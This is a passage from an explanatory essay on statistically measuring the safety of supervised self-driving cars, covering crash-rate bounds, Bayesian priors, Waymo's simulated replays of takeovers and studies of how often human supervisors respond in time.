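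In December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this included supervised driving. Nobody can use that total to update the October bound until Tesla separates supervised from unsupervised miles and reports the injuries for the same period.

The October figures exclude miles with safety monitors. They also exclude the San Francisco Bay Area, where the law requires a safety driver, as TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) explains. Test versions of the Cybercab that have steering wheels are left out too. Two of those test cars were in crashes with minor injuries in September 2026, according to the federal filings that AutoGuide describes, but Tesla's figure of zero does not include either crash.

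A driverless crash rate should exclude these miles, but without them the October report doesn't estimate the combined crash rate of a robotaxi and its monitor. A monitor ought to make the same car safer on the same streets. But Tesla presumably removes monitors first where it trusts the software most, so the cars that still carry one may be driving where the software fails more often.

### The failures needed to measure a supervisor

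Kalra and Paddock were writing about cars that drive alone. For a supervised car, the analyst also has to bound the miss probability, and a limit of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 autonomy failures without a miss. If those failures have to arise in ordinary driving, the distance depends on how often the car fails. At one failure every 75,000 miles, it is:

3,000 × 75,000 = 225,000,000 miles

California's test cars would take 45 years to drive that far at their recent pace. If the supervisors missed one failure, the test would need about 4,700 failures and 356 million miles. Testing for a limit of one missed failure in 100 would take only 22.5 million miles, but the bound on crashes from missed failures would be ten times as high.

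This takes longer as the car improves. A prototype that fails every 1,000 miles produces 3,000 failures in 3 million miles, but a car that fails once in a million miles needs 3 billion miles to produce as many. Supervisors may also be less attentive in the better car, so the developer can't measure them in the prototype and assume the result applies there.

These totals are for supervisors as a group. A test driver who covers 25,000 miles a year in the car that fails every 75,000 miles would encounter about one failure every three years. That is too few to judge from road records whether the driver is good at the job, and a group average could hide a few people who miss far more failures than the rest.

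Estimating the two factors separately saves driving only if researchers can measure the miss probability without waiting for real failures, for example by staging them on a test track. If the car fails every 75,000 miles and the supervisor misses one failure in 1,000, missed failures cause one crash per 75 million miles. An analyst who ignored the failures and counted only those crashes would need three times 75 million crash-free miles, or 225 million, to show that the rate is no higher than that. Estimating the miss probability from real failures on the road takes the same number of miles because it depends on the same rare event, a failure that the supervisor misses.

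Cars supervised by their owners cover these distances easily. Tesla's FSD has passed 16 billion kilometres, or about 10 billion miles, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека*. That is more than the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for measuring a death rate to within 20%, which they expected a 100-car fleet to take 400 years to drive. At one failure per 75,000 miles, Tesla's total would include about 133,000 autonomy failures. Before it could estimate a rate from them, Tesla would have to find them in its logs, and sort them by software version because the calculation assumes a constant failure rate.

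### Counting evidence from before the road test

The rule of three leaves out any evidence a developer had before the road test. In practice the developer has run simulations and may have built a separate emergency-braking system that engineers can check by conventional methods. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to include such evidence.

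In Bayesian inference, an analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the true rate lies below a chosen value. The 95% confidence in the rule of three is not a probability of this kind.

Choosing the prior is the difficult part. When a test produces few failures or none, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the whole prior distribution, and nobody has the evidence to justify one. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for only a partial prior. The analyst states how confident they are that the car already meets its design goal, and sets a lower limit on the failure rate, since even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre. Infinitely many distributions fit those two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence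 in the safety claim after the test.

In one worked case, the developer aims for a car 100 times as safe as human drivers and is 90% confident that it has built one. It wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. For a record without deaths, the worst-case prior gives a 90% probability that the car's death rate is exactly the design goal and a 10% probability that it is just above the human rate.

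At the start, the odds that the car is safe enough are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The death-free miles therefore have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. With p for the human death rate per mile and ε for the goal:

e^((p − ε)n) = 19/9, so n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) ≈ 69,000,000 miles

That is a quarter of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, and the reduction comes entirely from the prior. A developer that was already 95% confident would need no road miles. One with 50% confidence would need 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and one with 10% confidence would need 476 million.

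A developer that overstates its prior confidence will stop testing too early. Suppose it claims 90% prior confidence, drives 69 million miles without a death and announces 95% confidence. If its earlier evidence justified only 10%, the same formula gives only 19% after those miles. A car no safer than a human driver has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, compared with a 5% chance of passing the 275-million-mile test.

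A death during the test greatly increases the driving needed. To support a claim of no more than one death per 243 million miles after one death, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. A standard Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. The conservative method requires more because, after a death, its worst case assumes that a car meeting the goal would be almost perfect, which makes a single death strong evidence that the car missed the goal.

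The method also cannot support a claim that the car is safer than its design goal, however many failure-free miles it drives, because the partial prior does not specify how probable failure rates below that goal are. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assumption that is cautious for one measure of safety can be too optimistic for another, so the analyst has to find the most pessimistic prior separately for each claim.

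The result then depends on whether the developer can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with how many of the earlier systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. That works best for a simple safety system that can stop the car without relying on machine learning. Engineers can't yet prove that the learned software doing most of the driving is correct, and Zhao and colleagues say that justifying strong enough priors is an unsolved problem.

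An analyst could apply the same formula to supervisors. With 90% prior confidence that they miss no more than one failure in 100,000, about 750 failures without a miss, instead of 3,000, would support a limit of one miss in 1,000. At one failure per 75,000 miles, that would still take 57 million miles of driving. The prior would also be harder to defend than one for an emergency brake, because engineers can inspect a brake's design but can only judge supervisors by watching people do the job.

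## Reconstructing the crashes that supervisors prevented

When a supervisor takes over in time, nobody finds out what the car would have done. Suppose a test car is turning right while a cyclist comes up on the inside, and the driver grabs the wheel. The software might have hit the cyclist, or it might have braked half a second later and stopped with a metre to spare. The log shows the same takeover either way. Better supervisors also prevent more of the crashes that could be used to estimate how often the software fails.

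Developers try to work out what would have happened without the supervisor's takeover by running a counterfactual, or "what if", simulation. They restart the driving software on a computer from the moment of the takeover and let it keep driving. Counting the simulated contacts, however minor, is the most direct way to estimate a supervised car's autonomy failure rate, though it covers only failures that would have ended in a collision.

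### How a replay works

Google was replaying takeovers by 2015, and its self-driving project became the company Waymo at the end of 2016. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Restore the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, and feed the software the sensor data that the car recorded.
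2. Simulate the path that the car would have taken over the next few seconds.
3. Compare that path with the recorded movements of everyone else nearby, and look for any moment when the car and somebody else would have been in the same place.
4. Where there is an overlap, discard the other person's recorded movement and substitute a model of how a person would have reacted to the car's simulated path.
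5. Check for contact again. If there is still contact, estimate its severity from the object, the speed and the angle of impact.

Step 4 matters because the other people on the road were reacting to what the supervisor did. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian standing near a crossing. The supervisor sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the car keeps slowing and the driver behind, still following the recorded path, runs into it, though a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

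In Waymo's models, a person starts to react when events depart from what they expected, such as when the car ahead brakes. After a response time, the simulated person brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo calibrates the models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, with separate models for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each model gives only one response to a given situation.

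For its published counts, Waymo replayed each takeover with the software that was in the car at the time. A newer version might have produced fewer contacts, but that result would have been misleading because Waymo's engineers had already used the same takeovers to improve that version.

### Google's thirteen simulated contacts

In the 14 months to November 2015, Google's cars drove 424,331 autonomous miles on public roads in California and had 341 reportable disengagements, according to Waymo (2016). In 272 of them, the software detected a fault and handed control to the test driver with a warning. In the other 69, the driver took over without a warning.

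Google replayed those takeovers and found that 13 of the 69 would probably have ended in contact. 4brad's *Google releases detailed intervention rates*, a January 2016 blog post, quotes the company's breakdown of the 13, two of which involved traffic cones. Another driver's recklessness caused three of the 13, and the car's own behaviour caused the other ten.

424,331 / 13 ≈ 32,600 miles per simulated contact

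The 95% upper bound on the contact rate is one per 20,500 miles. Counting only the ten contacts that the car caused gives a rate of one per 42,400 miles. Both figures average over a period in which the car was changing. Eight of the thirteen contacts came in the first three months, so the figures probably overstate the contact rate of the late 2015 software.

The post suggests that human drivers may hit something as often as once in 100,000 miles, counting unreported kerb strikes and parking scrapes. By that rough figure, Google's software would have hit things about three times as often as people do if it had been unsupervised.

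The thirteen contacts don't include any from the 272 takeovers that followed a warning. The outcome of those without a driver is also unknown, because the car would have had to handle the fault itself. According to the blog post, a less capable backup system would presumably have taken charge and rarely made an error. But if even 5% of the 272 faults had led to a contact, the total would have doubled.

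Waymo's 2016 report covers 635,868 miles and 124 disengagements. It describes the replay again, and how engineers could create thousands of variations on each event by changing the timing, speeds and angles. The disengagement rate fell by 75% from the previous period, mostly because the software handed over control less often. Takeovers that drivers initiated, which had included all thirteen of the earlier simulated contacts, fell by only 19% per mile. The report's main text gives no new count of simulated contacts, so outsiders could not tell whether takeovers that prevented a contact had become rarer.

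### Waymo's count for 2019

Schwall and colleagues published a much larger count in 2020, covering Waymo's cars around Phoenix, Arizona. The cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and another 65,000 miles without one by September 2020. They drove only on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less, and not in heavy rain or dust storms.

The cars had 20 real contacts, one of them while driverless. Another 27 takeovers ended in contact when Waymo replayed them:

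6,100,000 / 27 ≈ 226,000 miles per simulated contact

That is about a seventh of Google's rate in 2014 and 2015. The software had no doubt improved, but the two counts come from different streets and perhaps from different models of human reactions, so the improvement may not be sevenfold.

Waymo often gives the totals as 18 real and 29 simulated contacts, although 20 contacts really happened. In two of those 20, the supervisor had already taken over, and the replay predicted a somewhat worse collision if the software had stayed in control. Waymo counted both as simulated. The original split of 20 real and 27 simulated is more useful for judging supervisors, because in those two events the supervisor acted and the car still made contact.

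More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Since 27 did, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles, and most were routine. Treating every disengagement as a would-be crash would therefore overstate the rate more than a thousandfold. The same mistake would overstate it only 26-fold for Google's 341 disengagements, mainly because that count already excluded thousands of routine ones.

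In nearly all of Waymo's contacts, real or simulated, another road user broke a rule or drove badly. In one replay, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign, and the Waymo car braked from 44 to 31 mph before they collided. In the most severe replay, an oncoming driver turned left across the car's path. Waymo expected none of the contacts to cause severe injuries, though it put the left-turn collision close to the boundary of the next severity class.

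The car's own manoeuvres played a larger part in six of the simulated contacts. In four, it was slowing to turn right with its indicator on when another car tried to pass on the right. In the other two, it moved sideways in front of a vehicle in the next lane, and one of those vehicles was travelling more than 30 mph over the limit.

### How often the supervisors succeeded

In each of the 27 simulated contacts, a supervisor had prevented a crash. To calculate how often supervisors succeed, an analyst also needs to count the crashes they failed to prevent. That count has to come from crash records, because disengagement reports contain hardly any of these crashes. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* notes that none of the disengagements that companies reported in California for 2016 ended in an accident.

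Waymo's supervised cars had 19 real contacts in 2019. The success rate depends on how many of those an analyst calls misses:

| Real contacts counted as misses | Saves | Misses | Share saved | 95% upper bound on the miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 27 | 19 | 59% | 54% |
| All except hits from behind | 27 | 6 | 82% | 33% |
| Only the two that a takeover softened | 27 | 2 | 93% | 20% |
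| None | 27 | 0 | 100% | 11% |

From the first row to the third, the estimated miss probability falls from 41% to 7%, a factor of six. The estimated failure rate, which counts both saves and misses, falls only from one per 133,000 miles to one per 210,000, a factor of 1.6. The replays therefore give a usable estimate of how often the car would have hit something without supervision, but a poor estimate of how likely supervisors are to miss a failure.

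Not all 19 contacts should count as misses, because 13 were hits from behind, many of which neither the software nor the supervisor could have prevented. Waymo's driverless cars are also often hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) looked at 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or an airbag deployment, and found that 48 were hits from behind. Half of those happened while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light.

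But leaving out all thirteen may overstate how often supervisors prevent crashes. Four of them happened at right turns or slip lanes, where the car had slowed almost to a stop to wait for crossing traffic. If the car hesitated when the driver behind expected it to go, the software was partly at fault, and an alert supervisor might have pressed the accelerator. Counting those four as crashes that supervisors failed to prevent lowers the share prevented from 82% to 73%.

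The other real contacts are harder to classify. A pedestrian or cyclist bumped into a stationary car, a car reversed into a Waymo at under 3 mph, another car sideswiped a Waymo while changing lanes, and a driver ran a red light at 36 mph. Each is a miss only if an attentive supervisor could have prevented it. Waymo's replays can't show whether one could have, because they simulate what would have happened with no supervisor rather than with a better one.

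*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) presents a model of how people avoid crashes, which Waymo (2026) uses as a benchmark of a careful, competent driver when it assesses its own cars. The model might also show whether such a driver would have avoided the car that ran the red light. A supervisor would need longer, though, because they would first have to notice that the software wasn't going to react.

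Analysts also risk counting saves and misses by different rules. If they exclude real contacts that somebody else caused, they should also exclude saves that somebody else made necessary, which would remove most of the 27. If that left only the six events in which the Waymo was turning or changing lanes, the miss probability could still be as high as 39%, even if supervisors had prevented all six.

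Google's figures have the same weakness. Thirteen saves without a known miss look like a perfect record, but by the exact form of the rule of three, the miss probability could be as high as 21%:

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

None of these counts comes close to supporting a figure like one miss in 1,000. They also come from unusually good supervisors. Waymo chose its operators for their driving records, trained them, restricted their use of phones and monitored them for drowsiness, and Schwall and colleagues warn against generalizing the operators' performance to other drivers. Car owners, who aren't selected, trained or monitored in this way, could do much worse.

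### Weak points in the replays

Test drivers take over frequently and early. In 2016, Waymo told its drivers to take control if they had any doubt about safety, whether because of the car or anyone near it. Simulated replays handle this better than raw disengagement counts, since a needless takeover leads to no collision in the replay and isn't counted. But early takeovers make the simulation harder, because if the driver acts five seconds before a possible collision instead of one, the computer has to predict four more seconds of everyone's behaviour.

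Early takeovers also provide little evidence of how supervisors cope with problems that leave them little time to react. A driver who takes over whenever a lorry approaches a junction too fast will be credited with preventing crashes without ever facing an emergency. That is good supervision, but it doesn't show what the driver would do if the software suddenly swerved.

The modelled human reactions are a larger source of error. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might never have happened, because the other person might have behaved differently, and that some harmless replays might have been real crashes if the other person had been distracted. A model that always gives one typical response misses this variation. Suppose one driver in ten would react too slowly to avoid a crash. Without the supervisors' intervention, 100 such takeovers would have led to ten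 crashes on average, but simulations using a typical driver would show none.

That could change Waymo's count a lot, because so many takeovers led to no contact in the replays. If just one in 1,000 of those 27,000 or more disengagements would have ended in a contact had a nearby driver been less attentive, the number of simulated contacts would double. Schwall and colleagues suggest reporting probabilities of contact instead as a possible improvement.

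The order of the steps may also lower the count. Waymo models human reactions only when the car's simulated path overlaps somebody's recorded one, so modeling them can remove a suspected collision from the count but never add one. For example, if the supervisor brakes hard and an approaching driver notices and stops, the recording shows the other car stopped. The replay then shows no overlap, even though that driver might have kept going if the supervisor had done nothing.

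Researchers studying other safety systems have met the same difficulty. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a simulation in which a car brakes in front of another controlled by a standard driver model. With the model's default settings, the cars never collided, because the model keeps very large gaps. The researchers then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive and recorded both crashes and the smallest gap in each run. Researchers replaying takeovers could also record the smallest gap, because missing a cyclist by 10 centimetres is still a dangerous failure.

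Engineers who test automatic emergency brakes sometimes make the opposite assumption. The method in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) assumes that other road users carry on as if the car had no effect on them, and that the car's driver isn't paying attention. Applying these assumptions to takeovers would produce more contacts than Waymo's method does. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) cites earlier work in which the choice of driver model had a large effect on the estimated benefit of driver assistance.

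Waymo also had to decide when its model of how other drivers react didn't apply. Late one night, a Waymo met a car coming the wrong way in its lane, and the operator took over. In the replay, the software stopped the Waymo, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The collision depends on Waymo's assumption that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved or braked. That assumption seems sensible, and it adds a crash to Waymo's results, but an alert driver might have avoided the crash.

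In all these cases the company evaluates itself. It owns the software, the recordings and the models of other people, and outsiders can't rerun the simulation. A crash in Mountain View in October 2018 shows the problem. A car to the left moved abruptly towards a Waymo's lane, and the test driver took over and steered into the lane on the right. According to the collision report by Waymo (2018), a motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The Waymo and the motorcycle collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

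Waymo's chief executive wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that a simulation showed the software would have slowed, moved slightly within its lane and avoided the collision. That is plausible, since the car had been tracking the motorcycle and the driver had not seen it. But TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* objected that Waymo had released no data to check the claim against. If the simulation is right, the takeover caused the crash, and the crash belongs among the "other crashes" in the formula. If it is wrong, the software might have hit the motorcyclist or the other car, in which case the takeover only replaced one crash with another.

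A company can gain from a favourable replay in a case like that. Waymo's 2020 count instead made its record look worse, by adding 27 predicted contacts to the 20 that had happened. No regulator had required the company to publish the contacts in that form.

Replays also start with a takeover, so they leave out failures that nobody noticed, such as running a red light at an empty junction. If a count includes dangerous situations as well as collisions, this omission makes supervisors look better than they are. It doesn't bias a count of collisions alone, because these failures were neither collisions nor prevented collisions.

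### Published counts since 2020

No developer seems to have published a comparable count of replayed takeovers since Waymo's 2020 paper. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety submission for European approval of FSD, covers real collisions, emergency braking and tests on fixed routes, but its overview lists no study of what would have happened without the supervisors' takeovers. Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collisions due to the software's performance. By the rule of three, such collisions could still happen as often as once every 264,000 miles with those drivers aboard. The mileage figure doesn't measure how many collisions the drivers prevented.

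Tesla also reports 74–84% fewer automatic emergency braking events in cars using FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Automatic emergency braking is a useful sign of near-crashes, but a supervisor who brakes early prevents the automatic braking as well as the crash.

Waymo's next large set of figures came from driverless cars, which have no takeovers to replay. Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* that all 20 contacts in Waymo's first million driverless miles were real. They add that Waymo still uses replays, along with other evidence, to decide whether new software is ready. Waymo therefore probably has later counts from replays that it hasn't published.

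Driverless miles can also be used to check the replays. If the 2019 replays were accurate, the same cars without supervisors would have had about 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or one per 133,000 miles. In their first million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had one per 50,000, nearly three times that rate. Chance can't easily explain a gap that large, but differences between the streets might, because by then the driverless service ran in California as well as Arizona. The driverless miles in the 2020 paper are a fairer test because they come from the same part of Phoenix as the replays, but there are only 65,000 of them. The cars had one contact over that distance, compared with about half a contact expected from the replays.

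## Measuring how often supervisors respond in time

Replays contain too few missed failures to show how often supervisors fail to step in. Attempts to measure this directly have produced very different results. A study of Tesla owners found no missed response in about 8,700 difficult situations, while in a test-track experiment more than a quarter of the drivers crashed. Both results are probably sound measurements, but not of the miss probability.

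### The parts of a response

Suppose the software is driving towards a stalled lorry it has not detected. The supervisor has to notice the lorry, realise that the car isn't going to stop for it, decide whether to brake or swerve, get a foot to the pedal or hands to the wheel, and complete the manoeuvre safely before the car reaches the lorry.

Someone driving manually knows that the car won't slow down for a lorry ahead until they brake. A supervisor may expect the car to brake by itself, and until the moment when braking should start, a car that is about to brake behaves exactly like one that hasn't detected the lorry. A supervisor who waits to see whether the car will brake has less time left to act.

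A camera can show where the supervisor is looking, and the car's logs show when somebody pressed a pedal or turned the wheel. Understanding is much harder to observe, so researchers have to infer it from a change of expression or posture, or ask the supervisor about it afterwards.

### Reaction times and the time available

The time available runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the last moment when a manoeuvre could still prevent the crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph, about 20 metres per second, when a lorry comes into view 100 metres ahead. Hard braking stops the car in about 29 metres, so the supervisor has 71 metres, or 3.6 seconds, in which to reach the brake. On a wet road the car might need 50 metres to stop, leaving 2.5 seconds. If a bend hides the lorry until it is 60 metres away, the supervisor has only 1.6 seconds even on a dry road. A supervisor who always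 takes two seconds to brake would stop in time in the first two cases but crash in the third.

The miss probability therefore has two parts:

**miss probability = share of failures where the response comes too late or never + share where it comes in time but is wrong**

The first part depends on how response times vary and how the time available varies. An average response time cannot supply it.

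The best-known reaction times come from California's old disengagement reports. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. Google's test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take over after a system failure (165 cases), and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84 seconds (487 cases). Other companies gave only upper limits, such as "less than one second", which were no use for the analysis.

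Under California's rules, response time ran from the car's alert until the driver took manual control. Because the alert spared drivers from having to notice the problem and from much of the work of understanding it, the figures mostly measure how fast people act after an alert. They don't measure how well the driver then steered or braked. They also exclude failures that triggered no alert, because these have no start time, and so they leave out all thirteen takeovers for which Google's simulations produced a contact.

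Even for takeovers after a warning, the average hides the slow responses that cause misses. The two companies' averages are almost identical, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.53 seconds at Google and 0.90 at Mercedes-Benz. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed shape that often fits reaction times, the share of late responses would be:

| Time available after the warning | Google's drivers too late | Mercedes-Benz's drivers too late |
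|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 27% | 26% |
| 2 seconds | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| 3 seconds | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 4 seconds | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The two groups do equally badly with one second available, but with four seconds, Mercedes-Benz's drivers would be late about nine times as often as Google's. These percentages are illustrative, because the slowest few responses may not follow the assumed distribution, and 165 cases are too few to check whether they do. Even if all of Google's drivers had responded within three seconds, the true share of slower responses could still be as high as 1.8%, by the rule of three.

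Reaction times also rose slightly as each company's cars covered more miles. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to growing trust in the software, but changes in the routes or the drivers might also explain the rise. The correlations were 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation in either company's times.

### MIT's study of Autopilot drivers

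In 2019 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by Lex Fridman, published a study of people using Tesla's Autopilot on ordinary trips. The cars carried cameras pointed at the driver and the road. According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, the cars covered 323,384 miles. Autopilot was on for about 112,500 of those miles (34.8%).

For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations", meaning challenging ones that might in theory have led to a crash. Several people judged each one until they agreed on whether the driver had anticipated it or responded in time, and they concluded that the driver always had.

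By the rule of three, no misses in 8,729 trials puts the 95% upper bound at about one in 2,900:

3 / 8,729 ≈ 1/2,900

The data don't support that conclusion, which would be an excellent result for untrained supervisors. The researchers started from disengagements, nearly all of which happen because the driver did something. If the car drifted over a lane marking and back while the driver looked at a phone, Autopilot stayed on and the event never entered the sample. Suppose drivers had faced 10,000 tricky situations and failed to respond in 1,000 of them, none of which led to a crash. The sample would contain only the other 9,000 and show a perfect record, as it would if drivers had failed to respond in 5,000.

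Sampling this way was probably a practical choice. MIT's wider research programme had 122 drivers in several kinds of car by 2017, and *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) mentions 2.2 billion frames of video of their faces. Nobody could watch all of that, but the car's data show exactly when Autopilot switched off.

The sample could have included drivers who took over late, but the researchers found none, which is good evidence that drivers who respond usually do so in time. A driver who missed a failure completely could have crashed, and there were no crashes. But the lack of crashes is only evidence about failures that would have caused a crash if the driver hadn't responded, and nobody knows how many of those the drivers faced. If Autopilot had made such an error every 1,000 miles, an invented figure, the drivers would have faced about 113 of them, and the upper bound on the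 probability of a miss would be 1 in 38.

Most of the 8,729 situations also didn't test quick reactions. In Slashdot's breakdown, which has a slightly lower total of 8,682, the driver took over before the situation developed in 90.6% of cases. Only 4.5%, or about 390, were rapid responses to something already happening. Even if the sampling had been sound, 390 successes would put the bound on the failure rate in urgent situations at one in 130.

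According to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the researchers noted that Tesla owners were unusually keen on technology, that the study had no teenagers or other high-risk drivers, and that problems might appear over longer periods. They also acknowledged doubts about how they had labelled the situations and how well their measure of vigilance reflected actual safety.

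Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote The Drive's article and is a persistent critic of Tesla, adds that the drivers were not a random sample. Some were owners who volunteered through flyers and online forums, and they might have wanted Autopilot to look good. Others borrowed MIT's cars after a background check, a review of their driving record and more training than a buyer gets. These are reasonable objections, though the effect of being filmed may have been small. One participant reported on Slashdot thinking about the cameras perhaps 1% of the time.

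The study does show that its drivers were engaged. They dealt with a tricky situation about every 13 miles on Autopilot, mostly before it became urgent. The same participant had learned that Autopilot handled hill crests poorly, and took over there. The researchers suggest that drivers learned the system's limits from frequent trouble, which kept them from trusting it too much. This is encouraging for cars that make frequent, familiar mistakes, but it may not apply to cars that rarely make mistakes.

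Later evidence on where drivers look is less favourable, it seems, but it doesn't contradict the first study. In 2021, MIT researchers analysed drivers' glances around 290 highway disengagements, all started by the driver and none critical, according to CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021). InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot attentiveness study results* reports that drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on, and that fewer of their glances were related to driving. But time spent looking away doesn't give the miss probability, and these data also started from disengagements, so they leave out anyone who was looking away and never took over.

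Tesla users have described such lapses. In an interview quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver recalled forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or on a phone call, until the car beeped and switched the system off. The lapse did no harm because it didn't coincide with a failure. Another user explained that when Tesla's newer software jerks the wheel, a driver who is holding it automatically disengages the system. A log could record that as a prompt response even if the driver hadn't yet understood what was happening.

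### Experiments with silent failures

Experimenters who stage a failure know that it happened, so they can count the drivers who do nothing. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three such experiments on a test track with 106 drivers. The crash rate comes from 76 of them, who had half an hour of faultless automated driving before an obstacle appeared in their lane and the car did not respond to it. Twenty-one of the 76 (28%) crashed, all while looking at the obstacle. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate is 37%.

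Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed video of the same 76 drivers and describe the set-up in detail. The participants' Volvo followed another Volvo at up to 70 km/h (about 43 mph) on a rural test road near Gothenburg. A safety driver in the back seat actually drove it, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". The obstacle, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag, first came into view from a crest about 11 seconds away. The car in front then hid the obstacle again, and swerved out of the lane when the participant was about three seconds from hitting the obstacle.

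The researchers had warned participants that the system couldn't handle certain situations, including objects in the lane. Sixteen participants got this warning in written instructions and the other 60 in classroom training. During the drive, anyone who looked away too long got a reminder. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore call the event a known limitation of the system, not a silent failure. For the supervisor, the two are much the same, because in both cases the car gives no warning and will crash unless somebody acts.

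| Group | Drivers | Crashed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 | 26% |
| Obstacle was a car | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Obstacle was a garbage bag | 46 | 13 | 28% |
| Reported high trust | 46 | 21 | 46% |
| Reported middling trust | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Reported low trust | 26 | 0 | 0% |

Keeping hands on the wheel had no detectable effect on the number of crashes or on how early people steered. It may help with other failures, such as a car drifting out of its lane. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road had to put their hands back on the wheel, and more of them then corrected a drift.

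In the video, high-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, typically 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. Among those who crashed, a third never touched the wheel, about half never steered and none braked. In a questionnaire afterwards, almost all of them said they had expected the car to act. They had noticed the obstacle but had not understood that they needed to act themselves.

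The link with trust is less certain than it appears from the table, because the researchers asked about trust after the event. Drivers who had just hit an inflatable car while waiting for the automation to avoid it may have reported more trust than they would have beforehand. Where drivers had been looking earlier also mattered. Of those who crashed, 70% had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, so a camera watching the driver could have identified many of them before the obstacle appeared.

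Whether a response counts as slow depends on the moment from which it is timed. The drivers had 11 seconds from the crest, but only three from the moment the car in front swerved away. At 70 km/h a car needs about 27 metres to stop under hard braking, so a driver relying on the brakes had to press the pedal within about 1.7 seconds of that swerve. Drivers could react later if they steered around the obstacle, as most of the successful ones did.

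Simulator studies published in 2026 add more kinds of failure. In *From Awareness to Intent*, 48 drivers each faced six silent failures on a simulated city route, after one practice failure. In some, pedestrians stepped out from behind parked cars; in others, the car drove towards roadworks. The drivers did not take over in 32 of 218 recorded cases, or 15%, even though the hazard or a clue to it was visible for at least eight seconds. Six failures for each of 48 drivers should make 288 cases, so 70 are unaccounted for. Depending on how drivers responded in those 70, the share for all 288 could be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

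Whether supervisors took over depended heavily on conditions. In the study, after adjustment for other factors, the odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones. A single miss probability would therefore be inaccurate for both day and night.

The 15% could also be too low, because the study counted a takeover as successful if the driver turned the wheel by more than ten degrees or pressed the brake by more than a tenth of its travel. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so it is unknown whether the manoeuvre would have worked. On average, drivers took over little more than a second before the collision would have happened, which at 30 mph is barely enough time to stop. Three-quarters of the drivers also had help that the owner of an ordinary car would not have, an experimental display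 showing what the car had detected or where it planned to go.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator for eight automated drives each. In every drive the car steered towards a motorcyclist, and the drivers could steer but not brake. In one version of the system, driver and software steered together all the time, while in the other the software gave up control when the driver pushed the wheel hard enough. Drivers reacted sooner and stayed further from a collision when they steered together with the software. The study measured reaction time from the start of the dangerous manoeuvre, so unlike California's measure it included the time drivers needed to notice and understand what was happening. Because the same people used both versions, the result also suggests that the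 miss probability depends partly on the car's design.

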